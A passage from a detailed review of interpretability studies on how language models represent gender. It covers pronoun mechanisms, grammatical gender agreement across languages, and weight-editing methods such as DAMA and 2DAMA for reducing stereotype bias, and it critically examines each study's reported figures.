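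In ordinary DAS, researchers have to choose how many coordinates to replace. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number too. It replaces a share of each coordinate i that depends on two boundaries, c₁ and c₂:

share replaced = σ((i − c₁) ÷ β) × σ((c₂ − i) ÷ β)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The method learns the boundaries while β gradually decreases. Trinley and colleagues lowered it from 50 to 0.1. With boundaries at 0 and 100, the shares for coordinates 50 and 150 start at about 0.53 and about 0.26. By the end they are 1 and 0, so the method replaces coordinate 50 completely and leaves coordinate 150 unchanged.

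Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions after which the model outputs the predicted pronoun. If binding predicts "she" for 100 pairs of prompts and the model outputs "she" for 78 of them, the accuracy is 0.78.

This number is hard to interpret without a baseline. Wu and colleagues used the method to study how Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, checks whether a price lies within a range. At the layer and position they highlight, accuracy was 0.83 with the learned rotation and 0.53 with a random one. They also applied the method to an untrained model that couldn't do the task. Accuracy there reached 0.69, barely above the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, and this small gain disappeared when they changed the prompts.

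Trinley and colleagues report no such baselines for their accuracies. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that the problem is worse when the rotation is replaced with a sufficiently complex non-linear function, which can produce near-perfect scores even in models that can't do the task. A rotation carries less of this risk because it is linear and less flexible.

### Separating the three mechanisms

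Trinley and colleagues made three datasets of 14,400 examples. In each, two mechanisms predict the same pronoun and the third predicts a different one. The technician uses "they" in the base prompt of all three examples below:

| Dataset | Customer in base | Technician in source | Binding | Recency | Stereotype | Isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR | she | she | she | she | he | Stereotype |
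| GS | she | he | he | she | he | Recency |
| RS | he | she | she | he | he | Binding |

The recency predictions are puzzling. None of the source prompts in these examples mentions a customer, so the last pronoun in the source is always the technician's. In the GS example that pronoun is "he", but the researchers list "she" as the prediction, which appears only in the base prompt. If they scored recency this way, an intervention that changed nothing would count as a success whenever the model already repeated the customer's pronoun.

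The researchers searched every second layer of six models for the highest accuracy on mixed data, then trained on each dataset separately. Each cell below gives the result of the search, followed by the accuracy on the dataset that isolates the mechanism.

| Model | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.78, 0.75 | 0.78, 0.80 | 0.74, 0.58 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.78, 0.89 | 0.60, 0.38 |
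| OLMo-7B | 0.94, 0.75 | 0.64, 0.84 | 0.67, 0.69 |
| OLMo-13B | 0.62, 0.76 | 0.72, 0.78 | 0.76, 0.89 |
| Gemma-9B | 1.00, 0.52 | 1.00, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.60 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.74, 0.93 | 0.76, 0.87 | 0.84, 0.95 |

No mechanism is strongest in every model, and Trinley and colleagues conclude that all three are present. In Gemma-9B, however, the accuracy for binding fell from 1.00 to 0.52 when the other mechanisms no longer predicted the same pronoun. Qwen-7B's 0.95 for stereotype is also weaker evidence than it looks, because stereotype predicts "he" for every occupation except nurse, and the model already tends to answer "he".

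The researchers also argue that the mechanisms are at different depths, but the layer numbers they report are inconsistent. For OLMo-7B, the table of search results lists layers 14, 14 and 16 for binding, stereotype and recency. In the same order, the accompanying text gives layers 8, 0 and 6, and a later table gives 8, 6 and 0.

Applying each learned rotation, unchanged, to all three datasets is a better test of whether the mechanisms are distinct. The recency rotation stands out; in Qwen-7B, it scored 0.90 on the dataset that isolates recency, while the binding and stereotype rotations scored 0.32 and 0.39. Those two rotations tended to do well or badly on the same datasets, so the researchers conclude that binding and stereotype overlap.

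The results for binding are weaker still. On the dataset designed to isolate binding, either the recency rotation or the stereotype rotation scored higher than the binding rotation in all six models. The researchers therefore probably didn't find a separate part of the vector for the technician's own pronoun.

Even a distinct binding signal could instead come from a mechanism that copies the first pronoun in the passage. The technician's pronoun comes first in these prompts, so both mechanisms would produce the same predictions.

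### What does 99.5% measure?

Trinley and colleagues next asked how the mechanisms combine. They adapted an approach from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who had combined three ways of finding a paired item in a list and matched models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. For pronouns, the formula gives each candidate a score:

score(a) = w_B × [a = b] + w_R(r) × [a = r] + w_S(s) × [a = s]

Here a is "he", "she" or "they", and b, r and s are the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype predict. Each bracket is 1 if the two pronouns in it match and 0 otherwise. Binding has the same weight whichever pronoun it predicts, while the weights for recency and stereotype vary with the predicted pronoun.

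For the technician prompt, suppose binding adds a weight of 1.0 to the score for "they", recency adds 1.5 to "she" and stereotype adds 0.5 to "he". Softmax then gives these pronouns probabilities of about 31%, 51% and 19%. If the customer used "he" instead, recency and stereotype would both add to the score for "he".

The researchers fitted the weights for all ten models and compared the resulting probabilities with the models' own using Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The full formula scored between 0.915 and 0.995, which they describe as explaining 91% to 99.5% of model behaviour.

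These figures measure how similar the formula's probabilities are to the model's, not how often the two favor the same pronoun. If a model gives "they" 55% and "she" 45%, and the formula gives the reverse, the similarity is still about 0.99, although the formula favors the wrong pronoun. A formula that always gave three pronouns equal probability would score about 0.92 against a model that gave them 60%, 30% and 10%.

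The model probabilities also come from patched runs, in which the researchers inserted the whole source vector into the base run at a chosen layer. The formula therefore describes how models respond to this intervention, and they may respond differently to an ordinary passage.

Removing parts of the formula shows how little the measure distinguishes between explanations:

| Model | Full formula | Without binding | Binding only | Recency only | Stereotype only |
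|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.932 |
| Llama-70B | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.889 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.908 | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.884 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| OLMo-13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.946 | 0.928 |
| OLMo-32B | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.946 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.898 | 0.926 | 0.915 |
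| Qwen-7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.700 | 0.856 | 0.870 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.964 | 0.962 | 0.864 | 0.935 | 0.947 |

OLMo-1B is the clearest example. Its stereotype is "he" for every occupation, so the version with only the stereotype gives the same three probabilities for every prompt. That version still scores 0.991, almost as high as the full formula.

Trinley and colleagues conclude that recency and stereotype provide most of the signal, and that binding contributes little or even adds noise. Most of the table fits the first claim, since binding alone usually gives the lowest score. This is clearest in Qwen-7B, which scores 0.700 with binding alone and 0.915 with recency and stereotype together.

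The evidence that binding adds noise is less convincing. It comes mainly from OLMo-13B, where removing binding raises the score from 0.953 to 0.975. But the full formula could match the smaller one by setting binding's weight to zero. The full formula can do worse only if the fitting procedure missed the best weights or the researchers evaluated it on different data. Neither would show that binding adds noise inside the model. In OLMo-13B, binding alone also scores slightly higher than the full formula.

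### Which attention heads copy the pronoun?

Trinley and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that bring the pronoun to the end of the prompt. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) had found two kinds of copying head in models such as Llama-2-7b: token-level heads, which copy the next token exactly, and concept-level heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word, even one made of several tokens. For example, "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that makes "ax" more likely when the model is only about to produce "w" is probably copying the whole word.

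Ablating the concept-level heads made models worse at translating words and finding synonyms. Without the token-level heads, models could no longer copy nonsense. With 32 token-level heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated word for word.

Trinley and colleagues propose that binding and stereotype use concept-level copying, because both connect a pronoun to an occupation, while recency uses token-level copying. This would explain why binding and stereotype overlap. But "he", "she" and "they" are single tokens, so the researchers couldn't use the "waxwing" test to identify the heads. They instead changed the order of the sentences and patched each head's output from one order into the other:

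| Test | Order in the saved run | Order in the patched run | Pronoun measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-level | Technician "he", customer "she" | Customer "she", technician "he" | "he" |
| Token-level | Customer "she", technician "he" | Technician "he", customer "she" | "she" |

The procedure selected the heads that most increased the probability of the measured pronoun when patched. As described, it may not find the intended heads. A head that always retrieves the technician's pronoun would write "he" in both orders, so patching it would change little. A head that copies the last pronoun would write "he" in the saved run of the token-level test, so patching it would make "she" less likely. But a head that copies the first pronoun would score highly in both tests, because the measured pronoun comes first in both saved runs.

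The researchers then set the selected heads to zero at the last position, one after another, and measured accuracy on 50 new examples:

| Model | Concept-level heads removed | Accuracy before and after | Token-level heads removed | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 11 | 1.00, 0.96 | 21 | 0.48, 0.76 |
| OLMo-1B | 11 | 0.94, 0.16 | 72 | 0.80, 0.44 |
| OLMo-7B | 11 | 0.80, 0.16 | 41 | 0.34, 0.08 |
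| OLMo-13B | 16 | 0.98, 0.70 | 61 | 0.68, 0.64 |
| Gemma-9B | 23 | 0.98, 0.86 | 49 | 0.80, 0.64 |
| Qwen-7B | 29 | 0.88, 0.30 | 1 | 0.46, 0.90 |

These are the accuracies the researchers list, but two of the differences they report don't match them. For the token-level heads, they give the differences as a gain of 0.40 for Llama-8B and a loss of 0.36 for OLMo-7B, whereas the accuracies differ by 0.28 and 0.26.

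In OLMo-1B, removing 11 concept-level heads reduced accuracy from 94% to 16%, while removing 11 random heads reduced it by only 7 percentage points, so the concept-level heads clearly matter for the test examples. Guessing among three pronouns would give 33%, so to score 16% the model must have systematically preferred a wrong one. The test examples were unusually easy for this model, which started at 94% on them but got only 42.8% right on the ordinary passages about two people.

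Removing the same number of heads from Llama-8B reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.96, a difference of two examples. Removing random heads reduced it at least as much. Trinley and colleagues suggest that this model spreads the copying across more heads. Backup heads could also have taken over, as they did in GPT-2 small.

The token-level results are more mixed. Trinley and colleagues describe this kind of copying as distributed across many heads, and in OLMo-1B they had to remove 72 heads to lower accuracy from 0.80 to 0.44. Removing 72 random heads lowered it by 0.22, so much of the drop may not be specific to copying. But in Qwen-7B, removing a single head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90.

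The gains in Qwen-7B and Llama-8B show that some heads push these models towards the customer's pronoun. The researchers interpret this as competition between recency and binding. But the customer comes first in the prompts for this test, so a head that copies the first pronoun would have the same effect. Passages about three people could distinguish these explanations. For example, if a passage introduces a doctor who uses "he", a technician who uses "they" and a customer who uses "she", in that order, the first pronoun, the technician's pronoun and the most recent pronoun are all different.

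## How do models handle gender agreement in languages with grammatical gender?

Most of the prompts so far involved the gender of a person, but the French sentence "La table près des lits est verte" ("The table near the beds is green") involves the gender of a noun. "Table" is feminine, so the adjective is "verte" rather than the masculine "vert". Unlike the name "Sarah", which is associated with women, tables have nothing feminine about them, and the German word for table, "Tisch", is masculine. The model has to retrieve the gender of the French word and ignore "lits", a masculine noun that is closer to the adjective.

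The article makes this example easier, because a model could copy the gender from "la" without retrieving anything about "table". It can't do this in "L'armoire près des lits est verte" ("The wardrobe near the beds is green"). Both "le" and "la" become "l'" before a vowel, so only "armoire" can provide the gender.

### Can a model learn the gender of a new noun?

The table example comes from *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2024), which tested whether a model can learn a new noun's gender in one construction and use it in another. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, on 80 million words of French Wikipedia. With familiar nouns, the LSTM chose the right gender 96.4% of the time and the transformer 91.6%. Both were about four percentage points less accurate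 on feminine nouns.

To make a new noun, the researchers averaged the embeddings of two nouns with similar meanings but opposite genders, such as "bague" (ring, feminine) and "bracelet" (masculine). They then updated the model once, using between one and ten sentences that revealed the noun's gender. The update could change only the embeddings. This table shows the LSTM's accuracy after a single sentence:

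| Word that revealed the gender | Word tested | Feminine | Masculine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article ("le" or "la") | Adjective ("vert" or "verte") | 82.4% | 96.5% |
| Article ("le" or "la") | Participle ("fixé" or "fixée") | 90.6% | 97.5% |
| Adjective ("noir" or "noire") | Relative pronoun ("lequel" or "laquelle") | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Participle ("brisé" or "brisée") | Relative pronoun ("lequel" or "laquelle") | 95.6% | 92.5% |

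The LSTM therefore applied the noun's gender in constructions where it had never seen the noun. The transformer needed about five sentences to do this well. Both models learned masculine gender more easily from articles, but neither had a consistent preference in the relative pronoun tests. We can't tell whether the learning sentence or the tested word explains the difference, because both changed.

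Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the masculine advantage could arise because French has more masculine nouns, or because speakers use masculine adjectives and participles by default in casual speech. In a similar test, 25 native French speakers also favoured the masculine. Unlike the models, they did so most strongly with relative pronouns, where their accuracy on feminine nouns was close to chance.

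These results suggest that the embeddings contain gender information that several constructions can use. But in the transformer, the update substantially changed the embedding of "le" as well as that of the new noun, even when the learning sentences didn't contain "le". The researchers suggest that the transformer may group words by gender because they occur together, without treating gender as a property of the noun. A simpler explanation may be that these models use the same embeddings for input words and for predictions, so "le" could have changed because the model assigned it a high probability in those sentences. Updating only the new noun's embedding, which the researchers propose as a next step, would help determine which explanation is right.

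### Gender features shared between languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for representations of gender in two larger models. Llama-3-8B learned mainly from English text, while Aya-23-8B was designed for 23 languages. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream in the middle of each model into features. To find the features related to gender, they:

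1. Trained a separate classifier for each language to recognise gender from the residual stream vectors of a sentence, added together.
2. Used attribution patching to estimate how much each feature affected the classifier's score.
3. Selected the 32 most influential features for each language and compared them between languages.

Attribution patching, which Chandna and colleagues used to rank edges, works in the same way for features:

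estimated effect = slope × (replacement activation − original activation)

The slope is how much the score rises when the feature's activation increases by 1. If the slope is 0.5 and the replacement lowers the activation from 4.0 to 1.0, the estimated effect is −1.5. The researchers used a more accurate version that calculates the slope at ten points between the two activations.

One feature, number 22860, was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Languages shared up to 50% of their top features for the same concept, but this figure covers number, tense and other concepts as well as gender. A shared gender feature would have to respond to the gender each word has in its own language, since the word for "table" is feminine in some languages but not in German.

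Some of these features may not be specific to gender. The sets for "masculine" and "singular" shared 40.6% of their features, compared with an average of 13.9% across all pairs of concepts. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this overlap to words that express both, such as the French pronoun "il".

When the researchers removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the accuracy of Llama's classifiers fell to 61%, which is near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. Both figures are averages over all the concepts, so they don't show how much gender alone depends on shared features. They also describe only the classifiers, and Llama might not use the same features to choose "verte".

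In a translation experiment, researchers set a single feature to an unusually high or low value while the model translated. The gender tests used English, French and German. Changing one feature was often enough to change the intended concept, such as by producing a masculine pronoun instead of a feminine one, and it usually left the other concepts alone. For some concepts, though, one feature often wasn't enough, and extreme values sometimes led to nonsense. Some features with a large effect on a classifier also had little effect on the text the model produced. A changed pronoun also doesn't show that the model would change an adjective to agree with a noun.

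Boguraev and colleagues provide further evidence that models share gender information between languages. The direction they found for prompts like "Mary lied because" in one language could also change the pronoun in others, especially those with similar grammar. Directions also transferred better to the same construction in another language than to a different construction, such as number agreement. Because the prompts name people, these results extend the work on English names but don't explain how a model handles the grammatical gender of nouns like "table".

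### Choosing the article before the noun

Articles pose another problem for models that write from left to right, because they usually come before the noun that determines their form. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested this with Spanish descriptions of 411 nouns. One was "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" ("The sea animal with eight tentacles is"), which should continue with "el pulpo" ("the octopus"). To choose "el" over "la" reliably, the model needs some representation of "pulpo" and its gender before it writes the noun.

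The researchers looked for this representation in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce an MLP's computation. On a similar English task, the largest model usually chose "an" correctly in sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely.

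The Spanish results were much weaker. No model chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it, and changing the features for the planned noun had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen found few such features, and some of those responded to the English word instead of the Spanish one. They suggest that Qwen3 may not be good enough at Spanish. The experiment is close to a direct circuit study of grammatical gender, but its negative result may not apply to models that know Spanish better.

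In German, the article depends on the noun's case, or grammatical role, as well as its gender:

| Gender | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

*Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) used these repeated forms to test whether models follow a rule based on gender and case or memorise which article fits which context. The researchers found changes to a model's weights that would make it favour a different article for one combination of gender and case, then measured the effects on other combinations.

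One change to GermanBERT was meant to replace the genitive "der" with the accusative "die" for feminine nouns. It raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points where a feminine noun needed the genitive "der", but also by 0.66 points where a masculine noun needed the nominative "der", even though both gender and case differed. The researchers kept the changes small to avoid damaging the model's general ability.

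They also compared the 1,000 weights that each change affected most. For changes between the same two articles, the most similar pairs shared 75% to 90% of these weights, averaged over six models. The figure was 39% for a control group of changes between different articles.

Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. But a model could also work out gender and case by rule, then use the same weights to produce "der" whenever the rule requires it. Changing those weights would affect every use of "der", so the experiment doesn't rule out an abstract representation of gender earlier in the model.

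Mewes and colleagues found that German models almost always matched traditional pronouns to the grammatical gender of nouns, even without a sentence introducing the pronoun. With the neopronouns "xier" and "en", agreement was close to zero unless the text had already introduced the pronoun.

### Articles for people

Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, identified attention heads that affect the choice of article in sentences about people, such as "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room". The English phrase "the housekeeper" doesn't mark gender, so a model translating it into Italian has to use "he" to choose a masculine article.

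The researchers studied three models trained for translation. They ranked the attention heads by how much they attended to "he" or "she" while the model wrote the profession and its article, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero. They used only sentences that the model had translated correctly with both pronouns. Each cell below shows how often the preferred article changed to the wrong gender, with feminine articles first and masculine second.

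| Model | Heads removed | Italian | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 to 6 of 1,024 | 74.3%, 9.5% | 79.1%, 4.3% | 74.7%, 6.2% |
| GemmaX2 | 12 to 17 of 672 | 49.6%, 8.2% | 51.9%, 8.1% | 51.1%, 5.0% |
| TowerPlus | 7 to 16 of 672 | 27.2%, 0.6% | 27.8%, 1.4% | 19.2%, 0.6% |

Removing up to 20 random heads made little difference. Manna and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a masculine default that "she" has to override. When they replaced the pronoun with a neutral one such as "they", the models used masculine forms 73% to 93% of the time in these three languages. This resembles the result for "The princess lost", where removing the female signal made the model predict "his".

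The heads might also carry information from "he", but removing it would have little visible effect if the model chooses the masculine by default. The selection method also misses heads that get the gender indirectly, through another word.

These heads help the model transfer a person's gender from an English pronoun to a foreign article. "The table" has no such pronoun, so a model translating it as "la table" must get the gender another way.

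### What might carry over from subject–verb agreement

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to trace the full circuit that makes an adjective like "verte" agree in gender with a noun like "armoire". Researchers have mapped the circuits for subject–verb agreement in more detail.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used activation patching to study subject-verb number agreement in Gemma 2B. They found that head 7 in layer 13 writes the subject's number along a single direction at the end of the prompt. A neuron in the same layer's MLP reads this signal and favours plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. They found the direction using English sentences, but adding it to the head's output in Spanish sentences made the model switch from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

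In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) compared the attention heads involved in verb agreement across 29 languages. The important heads were more similar among languages whose verbs change with the subject than between those languages and languages whose verbs don't change. English was closer to the first group when the verb had to change, as in "she speaks". A study of gender might therefore get different results for the French adjectives "vert" (green), which has a separate feminine form, and "rouge" (red), which doesn't.

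Gender agreement differs from number agreement, however. The "s" in "lits" marks the plural and means that there is more than one bed. The gender of "armoire" has no such meaning, and the model has to retrieve it from what it has learned about the word. The number circuits can't show how this retrieval works. The later steps, in which the model carries the information forward and selects a matching form, are more likely to be similar for number and gender.

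Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. In seven models, they selected the 1% of residual stream units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for each English construction. Different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of these units, while agreement and other constructions shared 6% to 8%. The gender and number tests for words like "herself" and "themselves" shared 23%, far above the 1% expected by chance, though most of the units were still different. The gender test again concerned people.

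Researchers could apply the methods directly to grammatical gender by patching activations between "L'armoire est" and "L'écran est" ("The screen is"), where "écran" is masculine but the article is the same. If they found a direction that changed "verte" to "vert", they could test whether it also changed "laquelle" to "lequel". If it did, that would suggest that the model uses one gender signal for several kinds of agreement.

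## Does retraining or rewriting the located weights reduce gender bias?

Researchers try to weaken a stereotype either by further training the located components on balanced text or by calculating new weights for them directly. A drop in bias doesn't prove that they found the right components, because the same change might have worked anywhere in the model. To show that the location mattered, they need to compare the effect with that of equally large changes elsewhere.

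### Three ways to find ten attention heads

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, made such a comparison in GPT-2 small. They used causal mediation analysis, ACDC and their own method, DiffMask+, to look for attention heads that bring gender information to the end of Vig and colleagues' profession prompts.

Patching one head at a time can miss heads that matter only as a group. Adding heads to a group step by step avoids this, but choosing ten of the 144 heads takes 1,395 tests on the dataset. DiffMask+ considers all the heads at once:

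1. Run the model on "The nurse said that" and on "The man said that", and save every head's output.
2. Give each head a mask value m between 0 and 1. Run the nurse prompt again with each head's output replaced by a blend: (1 − m) × nurse output + m × man output.
3. Adjust the mask values to reduce a loss with three terms. The first is the probability of "she" divided by that of "he". The second penalises using more than about ten heads, and the third is the KL divergence from the model's original predictions.
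4. Repeat with the other prompts, going through the dataset 200 times, and choose the ten heads with the highest expected mask values.

If one number in a head's output is 2.0 after "nurse" and −1.0 after "man", a mask value of 0.2 changes the 2.0 to 1.4. The third term favours heads that change the pronoun without disturbing the model's other predictions.

All three methods chose five of the same heads, but DiffMask+ also chose four that neither of the others did. Most of the heads were in the last few layers. The researchers intervened only at the end of the prompt, so they couldn't find heads that move gender information between earlier words.

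Chintam and colleagues describe ACDC as computationally inefficient and DiffMask+ as very efficient, but they give no running times. Patching each head of GPT-2 small takes only 144 tests on the dataset, so DiffMask+'s 200 rounds of training don't obviously take less compute. DiffMask+ may have more of an advantage in models with thousands of heads.

### Retraining only those heads

The researchers then trained the selected heads on 25,844 natural sentences with equal numbers of male and female pronouns, keeping the rest of the model fixed. For comparison, they trained ten random heads that none of the methods had selected, as well as larger parts of the model.

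The table gives averages over five training runs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The other columns show how often the model prefers the stereotyped option, so 0.50 means no overall preference.

| Parts trained | Perplexity | CrowS-Pairs | Winobias | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 23.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 27.84 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
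| Ten heads from causal mediation | 27.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Ten random heads | 27.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Attention in the last four layers | 26.67 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Whole ACDC circuit, including MLPs | 32.89 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Whole model | 34.16 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

Only changing the located heads reduced bias on CrowS-Pairs, which is the best evidence that location matters. On Winobias, changing random heads worked slightly better than changing the located ones, but neither effect was statistically significant. Even the best versions preferred the stereotyped pronoun for 81% of the profession prompts.

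Training only ten heads damaged text prediction much less than training the whole model. But perplexity rose by about 17% whether the ten were the located heads or random ones, so the damage was smaller because fewer weights were trained. Accuracy on gender agreement with words like "herself" stayed at about 95%, which suggests that the training didn't harm the model's use of factual gender in these sentences.

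The random heads could come from any layer, but most of the located heads were in late layers. Ten random heads from the last four layers would be a stricter comparison, especially since training all the attention in those layers gave the best WinoBias score and the smallest rise in perplexity.

### Removing gender directions from MLPs

MLPs were the target in Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*. Their method, DAMA, calculates new weights for Meta's LLaMA models. To separate stereotypes from factual gender, they used human ratings of each profession on two scales from −1 (female) to 1 (male). "Lifeguard", for example, has a factual score of 0 and a stereotype score of 0.6. They then fitted this formula:

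P("he") − P("she") = a_s × stereotype score + a_f × factual score + b

Here a_s measures the influence of stereotypes on the model's pronouns, and a_f measures the influence of factual gender.

To locate the bias, the researchers added noise to the profession's embedding, restored the output of one MLP at a time and fitted the formula to the results. In the 7-billion-parameter model, two regions stood out: layers 0 to 5 at the profession and layers 18 to 25 at the end of the prompt. They chose to edit the later region because it seemed to contain less factual information about gender, so the tracing alone didn't determine where they edited.

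For each MLP, they searched for outputs that would make the model predict "he", "she" or "they". They then used a statistical method, partial least squares, to find the directions in the MLP's responses to stereotyped prompts that best predict those outputs. If the columns of a matrix B are these directions, DAMA replaces the MLP's output weights W with PW, where:

P = I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ

Multiplying a vector by P removes the part that lies along the directions in B. Suppose there is only one direction, (0.6, 0.8), and the MLP's output is (2, 1) after "nurse" and (−1, −3) after "mechanic". Their dot products with the direction are 2 and −3. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the first output and −3 × (0.6, 0.8) from the second turns both into (0.8, −0.6), so the MLP's output no longer differs between the two professions.

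In the smallest model, DAMA removed 256 of 4,096 dimensions in each of nine layers. This table shows the results before and after the edit. The WinoBias gap is the model's accuracy on sentences that fit a stereotype minus its accuracy on sentences that contradict it, in percentage points.

| LLaMA size | Stereotype influence (a_s) | Factual influence (a_f) | Winobias gap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
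| 7 billion | 0.235, −0.005 | 0.320, 0.038 | 40.3, 31.5 | 26.1, 28.9 |
| 13 billion | 0.270, 0.148 | 0.351, 0.222 | 35.7, 31.1 | 19.8, 21.0 |
| 30 billion | 0.265, 0.105 | 0.343, 0.172 | 36.0, 26.7 | 20.5, 19.6 |
| 65 billion | 0.249, 0.185 | 0.316, 0.251 | 35.7, 27.2 | 19.5, 20.1 |

The edit almost eliminated the influence of stereotypes in the smallest model, but also 88% of the influence of factual gender. After "The boy stayed up because", the probability of "he" fell from 54% to 9%. After "The nurse laughed because", "she" fell from 39% to 5%, while "he" rose from 4% to 5%. The two pronouns are now about equally likely after "nurse", but the model rarely predicts either. The formula for influence uses the difference between the pronouns' probabilities, so both influences shrink when both pronouns become unlikely.

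Limisiewicz and colleagues report little effect on the models' other abilities. This is true for most of their tests, but the largest model's accuracy on easy science questions fell from 73.9% to 67.7%.

The researchers also tried two other methods on the same nine layers of the smallest model. LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the weights, reduced the stereotype influence to 0.144 but nearly doubled perplexity. MEMIT, a method for rewriting stored facts, had little effect. These comparisons show that the type of edit matters, but they don't show whether the location does. Extending DAMA to the last two layers made both bias and perplexity worse. The researchers didn't report an equally large edit in the early layers, which their tracing had also identified.

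### Trying to keep factual gender

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, tried to protect factual gender with a version called 2DAMA. They compared MLP activations for 219 professions with those for 13 pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Instead of partial least squares, they used LEACE, which removes the linear correlation between a set of vectors and a chosen property while changing the vectors as little as possible. Before removing a direction, 2DAMA checks what it represents and keeps it if:

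covariance with stereotype < t × covariance with factual gender

The paper describes this rule inconsistently, but this version fits its results. With the usual threshold of t = 0.05, the method keeps a direction only if its link to factual gender is more than 20 times as strong as its link to stereotype. The method would remove a direction that has a covariance of 0.10 with stereotype and 0.40 with factual gender, but would keep it if t were 1.

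The researchers prove that 2DAMA would preserve all factual gender information if the stereotype and factual signals used separate directions and met a further independence condition, but they consider this unlikely in a real model. In Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA removed about 99% of the stereotype signal from the edited layers, but also 54% to 69% of the factual signal.

| Model | Version | Stereotype influence | Factual influence | Winobias gap |
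|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 0.234 | 0.311 | 33.6 |
| | LEACE without protection | 0.118 | 0.171 | 22.9 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 22.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | Original | 0.244 | 0.322 | 35.0 |
| | LEACE without protection | 0.098 | 0.159 | 26.5 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 0.262 | 0.333 | 36.8 |
| | LEACE without protection | 0.084 | 0.157 | 18.8 |
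| | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 18.7 |

2DAMA kept 60% to 64% of the factual influence, but also 49% to 55% of the stereotype influence. In Llama 3 8B, factual gender had 1.9 times as much influence as stereotype without the protection and only 1.5 times as much with it. The protection may therefore have made the edit weaker rather than more selective in this model.

### Effects on translation

In the same study, researchers edited ALMA-R, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. They found the directions to remove from 11 layers by giving the model prompts such as "The doctor is busy", where it has to begin the German translation with "Der" or "Die".

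In the table, the stereotype gap is the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and those that contradict it. The male–female gap is positive if the model translates references to men better than references to women. The last column gives chrF, which measures how closely translations from English match human ones.

| Language | Version | Stereotype gap | Male–female gap | chrF |
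|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Original | 30.5 | 3.7 | 58.1 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 54.8 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.1 | −10.1 | 55.4 |
| Czech | Original | 26.3 | 2.1 | 53.8 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 49.9 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.4 | 7.2 | 50.4 |

The edits reduced the stereotype gap in both languages but lowered translation quality by about three to four points. Translation into English hardly changed. In Czech, the stricter edit also made the model much worse at translating references to women than to men. This would make sense if Czech translations default to the masculine, as Manna and colleagues found for Italian, French and Spanish. Preserving more factual gender reduced this problem in Czech, but in German it created a gap in the opposite direction.

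Edits based on German prompts reduced the Czech stereotype gap to 15.1, more than edits based on Czech prompts did. The two languages therefore seem to share some of the weights behind the stereotype. But the male–female gap in Czech rose to 21.6.

### The same edit in early, middle and late layers

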